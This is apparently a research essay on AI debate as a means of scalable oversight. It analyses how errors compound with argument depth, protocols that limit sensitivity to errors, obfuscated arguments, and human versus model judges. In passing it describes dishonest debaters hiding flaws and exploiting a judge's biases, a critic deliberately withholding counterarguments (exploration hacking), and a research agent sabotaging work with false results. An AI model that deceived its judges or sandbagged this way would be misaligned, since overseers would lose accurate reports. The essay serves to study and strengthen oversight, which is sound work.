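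Their alternative is the agent score difference. The experimenter has an agent argue for the true answer and records the probability *p*<sub>T</sub> that the judge gives to that answer. In a separate run, the agent argues for the false answer, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the probability the judge gives to that answer. The score difference is log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>. If *p*<sub>T</sub> is 0.8 and *p*<sub>F</sub> is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the credulous judge, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

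The logarithm is infinite if the judge gives a probability of zero, so the experiments used a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>F</sub>). On 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, an advantage of about 70 percentage points for the truth. The advantage was 62 points for an agent rewarded for agreeing with the judge's unaided opinion, and only 14 to 18 for consultancy. The number of turns made no significant difference. The demonstration was small and used one judge, and the agents lied because their prompts told them to.

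The same measure can show how depth affects the incentive to be honest. In a debate with a simple verdict, *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>F</sub> become the defender's chances of winning with a true claim and with a false one. Let *a*, *s* and *j* again be the defender's error rate, the critic's chance of picking a false subclaim and the judge's error rate. A false claim leads to another false claim at the next level with probability *s*. A true claim leads to a false one only if the defender errs and the critic finds the error, which has probability *as*. Each level therefore multiplies the gap between the two cases by *s* − *as*, and the judge's errors multiply it by 1 − 2*j*. After *d* levels,

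*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>F</sub> = (1 − 2*j*)[*s*(1 − *a*)]<sup>*d*</sup>.

The table applies this to the rates from the earlier eight-level example (*a* = 0.01, *s* = 0.95, *j* = 0.02), again assuming they are constant. The last column shows the judge's accuracy if debaters choose their own claims and 90% of those claims are true.

| Depth | True claim wins | False claim wins | Advantage of honesty | Accuracy, 90% true claims |
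|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.7% | 19.6% | 75.1 points | 93.2% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 33.3% | 58.8 points | 89.5% |
| 16 | 88.4% | 52.4% | 36.0 points | 84.3% |
| 32 | 84.8% | 71.3% | 13.5 points | 79.2% |

At 32 levels, the judge is still right 79% of the time, but a false claim wins almost as often as a true one. With equal numbers of true and false claims, accuracy would show the same decline, because the advantage (the difference between their win rates) is then exactly twice the accuracy minus one. The two measures differ when debaters choose their sides.

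If the error rates are constant, the advantage falls by about 6% per level in this example, so plotting it on a logarithmic scale against depth gives a straight line. If the line bends downward, some participant errs more often in deeper debates, and the error rates at each level can show which one.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also recommend looking at the worst cases, since a single successful lie could do serious damage. For a study of depth, this means plotting the advantage on the worst tenth of problems alongside the average. Identifying those problems requires several debates on each, because a false claim may win once by chance.

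## Why the form of the argument matters

A critic that picks a false subclaim 60% of the time may be very skilled or barely better than chance, depending on how many subclaims the argument has and how many of them are false. If only one is false, a random pick finds it half the time among two subclaims but 2% of the time among fifty. Some false claims need many false subclaims to support them, and a critic with no idea where the flaws are will often pick one.

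Li and colleagues built their October 2026 debate protocol around this difference. They call the relevant property fractional block sensitivity, or sensitivity for short. It measures how easily errors in a few subclaims can overturn the claim they support.

### A critic that picks at random

At each level of this protocol, the defender splits its claim into subclaims and labels each one true or false. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand computes the truth of the claim from these labels, and the defender loses immediately if the result contradicts its claim. The critic can then win immediately by showing that the split is more sensitive than the debate allows. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random to debate next, and the process repeats until the judge checks the final subclaim.

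Suppose a statistical assumption counts as sound if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. The defender says that two thirds of the papers do. If the assumption is unsound, at most half of them do, so the defender must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic that picks at random from the two thirds, without reading any of the papers, finds a false subclaim with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, and the sensitivity of this split is 4.

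Now suppose the defender says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. One mistake is enough to overturn the claim, so a random pick may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and the sensitivity is 50. If the debate allows a sensitivity of at most 4, the defender loses, even if exactly 50 papers do support the assumption. Li and colleagues accept this drawback because they think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many fuzzy judgments and would change if one of them were wrong.

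In the general definition of sensitivity, each subclaim has a weight of zero or more, and any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the claim must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, *ρ*, is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. The critic picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by *ρ*. If the claim is false, correcting the defender's wrong labels would overturn it, so the wrongly labelled subclaims have a total weight of at least 1 and the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

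With 66 of 99 papers in favour, losing the majority takes 17 reversals. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) shows that sensitivity never exceeds the smallest number of subclaims that settles the claim, but it can be far lower. Fifty supporting papers settle a majority of 99 whatever the margin, while the sensitivity falls from 50 to about 3.9 as the number in favour rises from 50 to 66.

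### The cost of picking at random

If every split has a sensitivity of at most *ρ*, a random critic stays on a false claim through all *d* levels with probability at least *ρ*<sup>−*d*</sup>. For five levels of the majority example, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024, while the tree has 99<sup>5</sup> (about 9.5 billion) claims at the bottom.

Catching a lie reliably takes a number of debates proportional to *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. In this example, about 3,070 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Repetition works because the random picks are independent, whereas a skilled critic may overlook the same flaw every time. If the judge makes no errors, repetition does no harm to true claims, since an honest defender that can answer every subclaim wins every debate. But a judge that misread one final claim in 1,000 would have a more than 95% chance of rejecting a true claim in at least one of the 3,070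 debates. The judge would therefore have to recheck any claim before ruling against the defender.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better under their assumptions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and the bottom claims are all different, any procedure that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − *ε* needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> questions to the judge. At 95% reliability and *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> = 1,024, that is 922 questions. The bound applies even if the procedure has access to the whole tree and can question the defender. Whichever bottom claims the procedure tends to check, it rarely checks some set of claims whose reversal would change the verdict.

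The proof treats the judge as a black box, so the critic can learn the judge's answer only by asking. This assumption is natural for human judgment but fails for generated logic problems, where the judge looks up a fact on a list that the critic can also read. A critic that follows the rules down to the missing fact doesn't need to ask the judge anything. On these problems, any critic should beat 1/*ρ*, and a good one can far exceed it.

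Low sensitivity can make the critic unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study a single model that proves its answer to a checker. If the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction *ε* of the judgments behind it were wrong, the checker can sample those judgments, and one of their protocols needs about 1/*ε* of them. They suggest adding redundancy to create this tolerance, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. But their method requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance, while debaters can split a claim as they go.

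### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) described the same property earlier and called it stability. Its protocol was designed for arguments whose flaws neither debater can find. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and the judge decides the last one.

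An estimator that suspects a flaw somewhere in ten subclaims can take a little off the probability of each. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't reliably point to an estimate that is badly wrong. This would be unfair to an honest prover if small doubts about the subclaims added up to a large doubt about the claim, hence the need for stability. A split is *ρ*-stable if the claim's chance of being overturned is at most *ρε* whenever each subclaim's chance of being reversed is at most *ε*. The paper proves that this is equivalent to a sensitivity of at most *ρ*. (An early version defined stability with conditional probabilities, which invalidated the main theorem. The corrected version uses the separate probability of each subclaim.)

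In both protocols, some true claims will lose because they have no stable argument, and the number of debates needed grows with *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. Their guarantees differ in strength. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over a collection of questions, so a dishonest prover may still win on some of them. For every prover there is an estimator that does well against it, but a different prover may require a different estimator. The paper therefore recommends updating the estimator several times in training for each update to the prover. The 2026 protocol's guarantee holds on every question, and the critic can use the same strategy against every defender.

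The number of subclaims matters too. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is manageable for three subclaims but exceeds 10<sup>89</sup> for 99. In the newer protocol, the critic in the majority example only has to pick a paper at random.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that mathematical proofs may not have stable arguments because they depend too precisely on each step, whereas conclusions drawn from many noisy experiments do not. In that case, debaters could prove the mathematical parts in a proof-checking language such as Lean and debate only the rest. Most generated logic problems, like mathematical proofs, depend precisely on each step.

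### When every premise is needed

Neither protocol's paper discusses generated logic problems, so the application to them here is an inference from the definitions.

Suppose a claim follows from only one rule, which has *k* conditions. Any false condition overturns the claim, so each needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is *k*. With three conditions per rule and five levels, *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> is 3<sup>5</sup> = 243, which is also the number of facts at the bottom of the tree. If one fact is missing, a random critic finds it in one debate out of 243, so the judge might as well check every fact. The majority tree needs more debates (1,024), but has about 39 million times as many claims at the bottom as this one.

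Regrouping the argument doesn't change this. Eight necessary premises in a single step have a sensitivity of 8, and arranging them in pairs over three levels also gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the sensitivity of a combined argument is at most the product of the sensitivities at its levels, and that the two are equal under fairly general conditions. Turning a chain of 1,000 inferences into a ten-level tree therefore helps a skilled critic, which has only ten choices to make, but a random critic still has to pick from about 1,000 possibilities.

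A random critic should favour the larger branches of an uneven tree. Bo's proof rests on three facts, two of them under "rough". If "Bo is cold" is missing, a critic that chooses evenly at each level finds the gap one time in four, while a critic that picks "rough" two thirds of the time finds any one missing fact one time in three. So the right baseline for a problem with a single gap is one divided by the number of facts in the proof. For a median ProLong program of depth 10, whose 268 facts are split between two queries, that is about 1 in 134.

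The sensitivity also depends on which side the defender takes. To argue that "Bo is green" does *not* follow, a defender only has to label one condition false at each level. The critic challenges that condition, and if Bo is green, the debate always ends at a fact that is on the list, so the sensitivity is 1 and the critic needs no skill. (If several rules could prove the claim, the defender has to show that each of them fails, which raises the sensitivity again.) The hard work of finding the missing fact moves from the critic to the honest defender. An experiment that lets models defend both verdicts should record whether the defender or the critic had to search.

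### When there are several proofs

If a claim is false, every proof of it contains something false. So when a defender gives several separate proofs of a false claim, the critic can pick any of them and be sure it is flawed, but the critic still has to find the flaw.

In an example from *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. The PIN and fingerprint proofs each use three premises and share one, while the escort proof uses two others. If the defender asserts all seven premises but Emma cannot enter, as few as two of them may be false, so a critic that picks one of the seven at random might succeed only two times in seven. But at least one of the two escort premises must be false, so a critic that picks at random between those succeeds at least half the time, and the sensitivity is 2.

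In general, when proofs have no premises in common, the sensitivity equals the number of premises in the shortest one. Adding a second proof of the same length makes the tree larger but doesn't change how hard the random critic's task is. The sensitivity can fall below the length of the shortest proof only if the proofs overlap the way majorities do.

Ordinary rules can produce such an overlap. Suppose whether Bo is kind depends on three conditions, being rough, quiet and round, and the defender says Bo meets all three. The table shows three ways to write the rules, and what happens if every claim in a five-level tree follows the same pattern.

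| Bo is kind if Bo meets | Rules needed | False conditions if Bo isn't kind | Sensitivity | *ρ*<sup>5</sup> | Facts to delete to make the top claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three conditions | 1 | at least 1 | 3 | 243 | 1 |
| any two | 3 | at least 2 | 1.5 | 7.6 | at least 32 |
| any one | 3 | all 3 | 1 | 1 | all 243 |

All three trees have five levels, three subclaims per claim and 243 facts, so they differ mainly in sensitivity. The first has fewer rules, so the experimenter would have to add irrelevant ones to make the texts equally long. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that only the first tree allows a near miss, in which one absent fact makes the claim false.

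The middle row also requires a change to the debate's rules. If the defender may cite a single rule and state only its two conditions, a false claim can rest on one true and one false condition, and the sensitivity is 2. The defender must therefore label all three conditions, as in the protocol of Li and colleagues. Labelling one of the three as false would also raise the sensitivity to 2, so the debate needs a sensitivity limit of 1.5 to rule that out.

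### Building problems with a chosen sensitivity

Existing benchmarks mostly correspond to the first row. Juran and colleagues found separate sets of sufficient premises in only 0.3% of ProofWriter's depth-5 problems and in none of FLD×2's. ProLong and the certified problems have a single proof by design. A compounding experiment on any of these would measure how debate handles arguments that fail if any part fails, but would provide little information about arguments with redundant evidence.

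LogicGraph is an exception. It has 900 problems, each with between 2 and 19 minimal premise sets (sets that prove the conclusion, but no longer do if any premise is removed). The generator works backward from the conclusion to build one proof, then returns to an intermediate claim and adds another way to support it. New premises get fresh symbols so that they can't accidentally create further proofs, and a theorem prover checks the result. A third of the problems have eight or more minimal premise sets. According to the audit by Juran and colleagues, none of those problems has a premise that every proof needs.

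Their own generator accepts requests for exactly one proof or for at least a given number. But the number of proofs does not reliably indicate sensitivity to errors in the premises, because many proofs may use the same premises in a different order. For example, all 42 minimal proofs of the chain from *a* to *f* need the same six premises, so the sensitivity is 6, the same as for a single proof. In FLD×2, 17% of depth-5 problems have several proofs of this kind, and an experimenter who counted proofs would wrongly conclude that these problems had redundant support. It is safer to list the minimal premise sets and have a program compute the sensitivity from them.

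Natural arguments can hide a similar dependence. An early version of prover-estimator debate made arguments stable by taking a majority vote over several pieces of evidence for each subclaim. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* examines the assumption that those pieces are independent, an assumption nobody can verify by questioning the judge. Ten studies that reuse one faulty dataset offer little more support than a single study. In a generated problem, a program can trace every claim to its facts and find any facts the proofs share.

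### Comparing a critic with chance

An experimenter who knows the sensitivity can work out how many debates a random critic would need to match a critic with success rate *s*. A critic with *s* = 0.95 catches 77% of false claims over five levels. To do as well, a random critic needs about 360 debates per claim if all three conditions are necessary, but only 11 if any two are enough.

Random picking succeeds at a rate of at least 1/*ρ*, and the rate can be higher because a false claim may rest on more false subclaims than necessary. A solver can compute the exact rate for each problem, and the experimenter can report it next to *s* at every level. Random picks should replace the critic at any level where it scores below this rate, perhaps because the defender has learned to steer it toward true subclaims.

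## Hidden flaws, uncertain evidence and other limits on what the tests show

In a debate over a generated proof, a patient reader can always find the flaw in a false claim by following the rules to a fact that is missing from the list both debaters can see. Real arguments can contain flaws that neither debater can find, and many of their steps are only probably right. Error rates measured on generated problems may therefore not hold for real arguments, although experimenters could add some of these difficulties to the problems.

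### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to block several dishonest tactics, such as evading questions, but one tactic kept working. The dishonest debater built a large argument for the wrong answer, with a few false steps that neither side could identify. The honest debater knew the answer was wrong, but could only reply that each step had a small chance of being false.

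The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It asserts the subclaim, argues that the answer follows from it, and then defends both assertions in the same way. Barnes and Christiano give a version in pure logic. Suppose F is false and nobody in the debate knows whether A, B and C are true.

```
F                                                     (false)
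├── A
│   ├── if B, then A
│   └── if (if B, then A), then A
└── if A, then F
    ├── if C, then (if A, then F)
    └── if (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F)
```

An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the four claims at the bottom is false. If A is true, the flaw is under "if A, then F", and C determines which of the two claims it is. If A is false, the flaw is under A, and B determines which claim it is. A critic with no information about A, B and C has a 50% chance of choosing correctly at each level. After ten levels, one of 1,024 claims is false.

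The judge can't solve this by distrusting large arguments, because honest arguments can look the same as flawed ones. In both cases, a single error would ruin a long argument, one debater says an error is unlikely, and the other says there must be one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it takes many flaws to overturn it (low sensitivity).

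The evidence that debaters can hide flaws in long arguments is a set of worked examples by a small group. The group could construct such arguments for all the physics questions it was studying, but it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic's value was less clear in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater has easier ways to cause confusion there.

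Writing out the whole argument for a checker would expose the flaw, but that is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation a human can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the version the AI can judge is short.

Generated proofs rarely create this situation, because a solver can find the gap almost at once. The physics debates also differ in that the honest debater had some other reason to think the answer was wrong, while in a generated problem a debater usually learns that a claim is false by finding the gap.

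However, whether a flaw is hidden depends on the debater. A model that isn't allowed to run code may be unable to find a gap 22 levels down. A simple change would be to choose problems that are too deep for the debaters and tell both of them the correct verdict. The critic would then know that the claim is false without knowing why, like the honest physicist.

Such problems would soon be too easy for stronger models. A test that stays hard for longer could use subclaims that are easy to create but hard to settle, such as claims about the factors of a product of two large primes. The defender claims that the product has no prime factor below some limit, then splits the range below the limit in half and claims that neither half contains one. The experimenter makes the claim true by picking two primes above the limit, or false by picking one above and one below. After six splits, a program that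 knows the factors checks the remaining range. A critic that doesn't know them will catch a false claim in about one debate out of 64. If the experimenter tells the critic the factors, it should catch nearly all false claims, even though the argument is the same.

Barnes and Christiano give a related example in which a dishonest debater denies that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 has any prime factors. They doubt that this would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The same objection applies to the task above. A judge that knows factoring is hard may distrust any claim about factors. The results would therefore show how a protocol handles a hidden flaw, but not whether a judge could recognize the danger in an ordinary argument.

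A task like this would be a natural test for prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models judging the final subclaims. The players did not become more truthful, but settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

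Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, not just a lack of scale. One tiny model is thin evidence for that. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so it may have been too weak to follow the rules. Still, a proof about the best strategies doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

### Steps that are only probably right

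*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to make it honest.

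Part of the safety case compares debate with an imaginary process that would expand every branch of the argument tree and have a simulated human judge rule on every claim at the bottom. The developer has to show that debate gives almost the same answers as this process, and that the process is usually right. Debates on generated problems can test only the first claim. In Bo's world, for example, expanding every branch and checking every fact gives the right answer by construction.

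The correctness of the full process depends partly on the human judgments it simulates. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes in those judgments to average out over training, but the debaters would learn to exploit systematic ones. A developer could compare human judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but the results might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

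An experimenter can build a systematic bias into a generated problem. Suppose a program plays the judge and misreads 2% of the facts in each of two conditions. In the first, the errors fall on random facts. In the second, they all fall on facts about one person, so a defender that discovers the bias can steer false arguments toward that person. Training defenders against both judges would show how much more damage the systematic errors do.

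Uncertainty is harder to add, because it changes what counts as an error. If an argument needs 64 independent facts and each is 99% likely to be true, the whole argument has only a 53% chance of holding up. Small differences in probability can matter in real debates too. Barnes and Christiano expanded two honest physics arguments less than halfway, and each tree already had around 30 claims. The largest disagreement at the bottom was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

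A debater can correctly judge a claim to be 98% likely and the claim can still turn out to be false. When evidence is uncertain, the step error rate therefore has to measure how far a debater's probabilities are from the correct ones. A generator could provide the correct probabilities by giving each fact a known probability and computing the probability of every claim that depends on those facts.

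The debate would also need a different reward. Barnes and Christiano describe a dishonest debater that gives a claim a 99.99% probability when the honest answer is 98%. If the reward goes to whichever debater gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. Exaggerating then gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09 points.

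Some knowledge may not fit into an argument tree. An experienced researcher can often tell that an experiment won't work without being able to prove it from premises a layperson could check. Buhl and colleagues see this as a particular risk in AI research, where much depends on taste. In one task suggested for this problem, the debaters argue over whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. The experimenter knows the answer but has no list of steps on which to count errors.

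### Human judges and model judges

Most experiments on generated problems will use models as judges, because thousands of human verdicts are expensive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives some reason to worry about replacing human judges with models. The debates covered 100 pairs of claims on ten little-known topics. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

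Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which is too small to show that the final figure is above chance. Some of the rise could also have come from people who had guessed the first time and guessed again. But another group, apparently of 127 people, also read debates, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. It did not rise further when they then discussed the debates with one another. Together, the two groups gave 133 correct answers out of 219, or 61%, which is clearly better than chance.

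The paper's title overstates the contrast with models. To put them in a similar position, the researchers added a correct or incorrect general belief to the models' instructions.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, both groups combined | 47.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% | 52.5% |
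| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% | 50.8% |

The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were statistically significant, and Gemini's gain was nearly as large as the human gain. Small open models did worst. Without any instructed belief, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after the debates, no better than chance.

A belief that a model is told to hold is also a poor imitation of a real one. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may just have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective.

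The study's questions were hard because people didn't know the facts, not because they required long chains of reasoning, so the results don't show whether people are better than models at judging deep arguments. Showing people some of the final claims from generated debates would test this directly. If the judge sees only one fact or rule, each verdict takes little time, and 300 verdicts would measure an error rate of 3% to within about two percentage points.

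The choice of human judges would matter too. Barnes and Christiano found that many online workers judged carelessly. They eventually accepted only those who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges were careful but not experts.

### Errors that a debater chooses

Models drift toward answering "unprovable" on deep generated problems, which suggests that they mostly fail by not finding a proof that exists. A dishonest debater instead looks for the place where a false statement is hardest to notice, and it may not even need a false statement.

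The dishonest debaters that Barnes and Christiano encountered shifted the meanings of words and sometimes made only true claims that together implied something false. Generated debates use fixed sentence templates, which rule out both tactics. This makes errors easy to count, but a good score is therefore no evidence that a protocol can handle ambiguity.

A generator could bring ambiguity back in a controlled way. For example, the list could contain the fact "Bo is light", which refers to colour, and the rule "light things float", which refers to weight. Only the debaters receive a glossary with the two meanings. A defender can argue that Bo floats, and a judge that looks up "Bo is light" will find it on the list. The solver treats the two meanings as different words, so the experimenter still knows that the claim is false.

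This would allow a direct test of cross-examination as a remedy. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the experimenter saves a copy of it. The critic can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. A defender that relies on both meanings of "light" must commit to one in advance or risk contradicting itself. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate lacks this protection.

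Researchers can also study errors in realistic arguments. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on what was wrong. They tested whether eight models from 2024 and 2025 could tell that a solution was flawed and whether the models could identify the flaw.

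The hardest set contained arguments that reached the correct verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the error in 40% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26%. The human baseline was low partly because the experts disagreed about what the error was. In generated problems, the location of the error can always be determined objectively.

Even these errors may not resemble those of a dishonest debater. Recchia and colleagues took some from models' real mistakes and had models or experts write others. They warn that models trained in debate or trying to deceive could make different kinds of errors. The best way to learn which errors a dishonest debater would choose is to train one and see where it misleads. This is practical with generated problems because a program can score every debate.

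A critic could also fail on purpose. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy during training so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never use a certain counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. They say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

On a generated problem, the experimenter can look for signs that a critic is hiding what it knows. If the critic can point to the missing fact when asked privately but keeps disputing something else in the debate, its error rate doesn't reflect a lack of ability. This check would miss a critic that hides its knowledge in both settings.

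### When the errors disappear

DeepSeek-V4-Flash already solves the certified problems without a mistake, and as models improve, they may make few errors on any problem a generator can produce, leaving little to study. This limit also applies beyond logic puzzles, as Recchia and colleagues report that the best models already match or beat the expert baselines on most of their datasets.

A flawless result still puts an upper limit on a critic's error rate. If a critic makes no errors in 3,000 independent choices (375 eight-level debates), we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. At or below that rate, it would get through 100 levels without a mistake at least 90% of the time. Few experiments with human experts could run enough debates to establish such a limit.

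Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, report that rewording logic questions while preserving their meaning reduced GPT-5's performance by 27%. (They call this logical obfuscation, which is unrelated to obfuscated arguments.) But errors caused by odd wording may depend on how many sentences a model reads, not on how many reasoning steps it takes. An experimenter who reworded problems this way would need to apply the same kind of rewording at every depth.

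A more serious objection is that real debaters will probably have code interpreters. Banning these tools lets a test measure a debater's own reasoning, but the resulting error rates on generated proofs may describe exactly the work that real debaters will leave to software. Debate is also least needed for the parts of an argument that a program can settle.

One answer is to generate the logical structure first and then hide it in ordinary prose, as CLUTRR does with its family stories. A debater can't use a solver until it has worked out from the text who is related to whom, so the errors would occur in that reading. The experimenter still knows every relation. However, the errors would be about individual facts rather than inferences, so they might not grow with depth in the same way.

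### Graphs of claims without language

A 2026 proposal called synthetic scalable oversight takes the opposite approach and removes language entirely. It represents a field of argument as a random graph whose nodes are claims and whose connections show how the claims affect one another. Very small neural networks learn to debate or cooperate inside the graph. Researchers can make the graphs as large as they like, even larger than any argument that today's models or people could handle.

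In the proposed model of debate, the graph describes what the judge thinks, including how plausible the judge finds individual claims and how one claim affects another. The correct answer is whatever the judge would conclude after seeing every claim in the graph. The debaters take turns adding claims to a transcript, and the judge computes the probability of the disputed claim from the transcript alone. A debate works well if this probability is close to the one the whole graph would give.

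For example, suppose a judge starts with even odds on a disputed claim. Two independent claims in favour would multiply the odds by 4 and by 3, and one claim against would divide them by 6. With all three, the odds are 2 to 1, so the judge should accept the disputed claim with 67% confidence. But if each debater may add only one claim, the debater in favour will choose the one that multiplies the odds by 4, and the opponent will choose the one that divides them by 6. The odds are then 2 to 3, so the judge has only 40% confidence in the disputed claim and wrongly rejects it, although neither debater has said anything false or chosen badly.

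A critic's inability to find a flaw is a different failure from the compounding of errors. The proposal assumes for simplicity that the debaters know the entire graph, so it doesn't include such a critic. To study compounding, or obfuscated arguments, researchers would have to limit what each debater can see. The proposal suggests one way to do this, in which knowing one argument makes it easier to think of another.

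The researchers have not yet run any of these debates. Their experiments studied cooperation in mathematics. The nodes were theorems and their negations, and the connections represented how much proving one would help prove another. Agents with fewer than 10,000 parameters could try to prove a statement, propose new ones, estimate which were true, and share their results. An automatic search through about 4,000 reward schemes found one under which the agents proved more of the target theorems, and proved them sooner, than under three hand-designed schemes. Dozens of training runs took minutes on eight graphics processors.

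That speed is the main attraction, but the results depend on whether the graphs resemble real arguments. The researchers call making the graphs realistic the most important and most difficult part of the method. They considered tuning their graphs to match mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, but mathlib leaves out second proofs of the same result and theorems that nobody would want. On a graph with no useless theorems, rewarding agents for proving anything looks like a good scheme.

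Another idea is to have language models write many statements about a question and identify the connections between them. This would include more of the bad ideas, but it costs more and makes the graph depend on the models' judgments. Different types of random graph could also favour different protocols, so a result for one type might not hold for another.

The researchers propose two checks. One is to let the tiny trained networks direct real language models and see whether the strategies still work. The other, which they consider the most important next milestone, is to see whether debate protocols rank in the same order on the graphs as in natural-language experiments. Debates on generated proofs could serve as an intermediate test, because they use real models and real text, but the experimenter knows the graph exactly.

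### What it means to pass or fail

People usually defend simple tests as a way to rule out protocols. A protocol that fails even in a world as simple as Bo's seems unlikely to work on a long report about public policy or scientific experiments, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives as an example of output a supervisor can't check.

This defence is mostly right, but generated problems are not easier in every respect. Most of their proofs fail if a single fact is missing, while a good case for a medical treatment may survive several bad studies. Models can also do much worse on invented or renamed material than on familiar topics, as they did in Mystery Blocksworld. Debate might therefore fail on fragile proofs about invented creatures and still work for robust arguments about ordinary subjects. The evidence against debate would be much stronger if it also failed on problems with overlapping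 evidence and familiar content, and if a solver playing the critic could win the same debates.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a protocol can pass if the test never exposed it to the relevant problem. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, has said that experiments since the original debate paper were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and he wants more datasets that try to produce such arguments. Buhl and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments used one reading-comprehension dataset and simple protocols that did not go far down the argument tree.

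Passing a harder test could be stronger evidence that a protocol works on real arguments, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we think a protocol has a 50% chance of working on real arguments. A protocol that works would pass the generated test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 80% of the time. A failure would lower our estimate to 20%, but a pass would raise it only to 54%. Now suppose hidden flaws, ambiguous words and a biased judge made the test harder, so that bad protocols passed only 40% of the time while good ones still passed 95% of the time. A pass would then raise our estimate from 50% to 70%.
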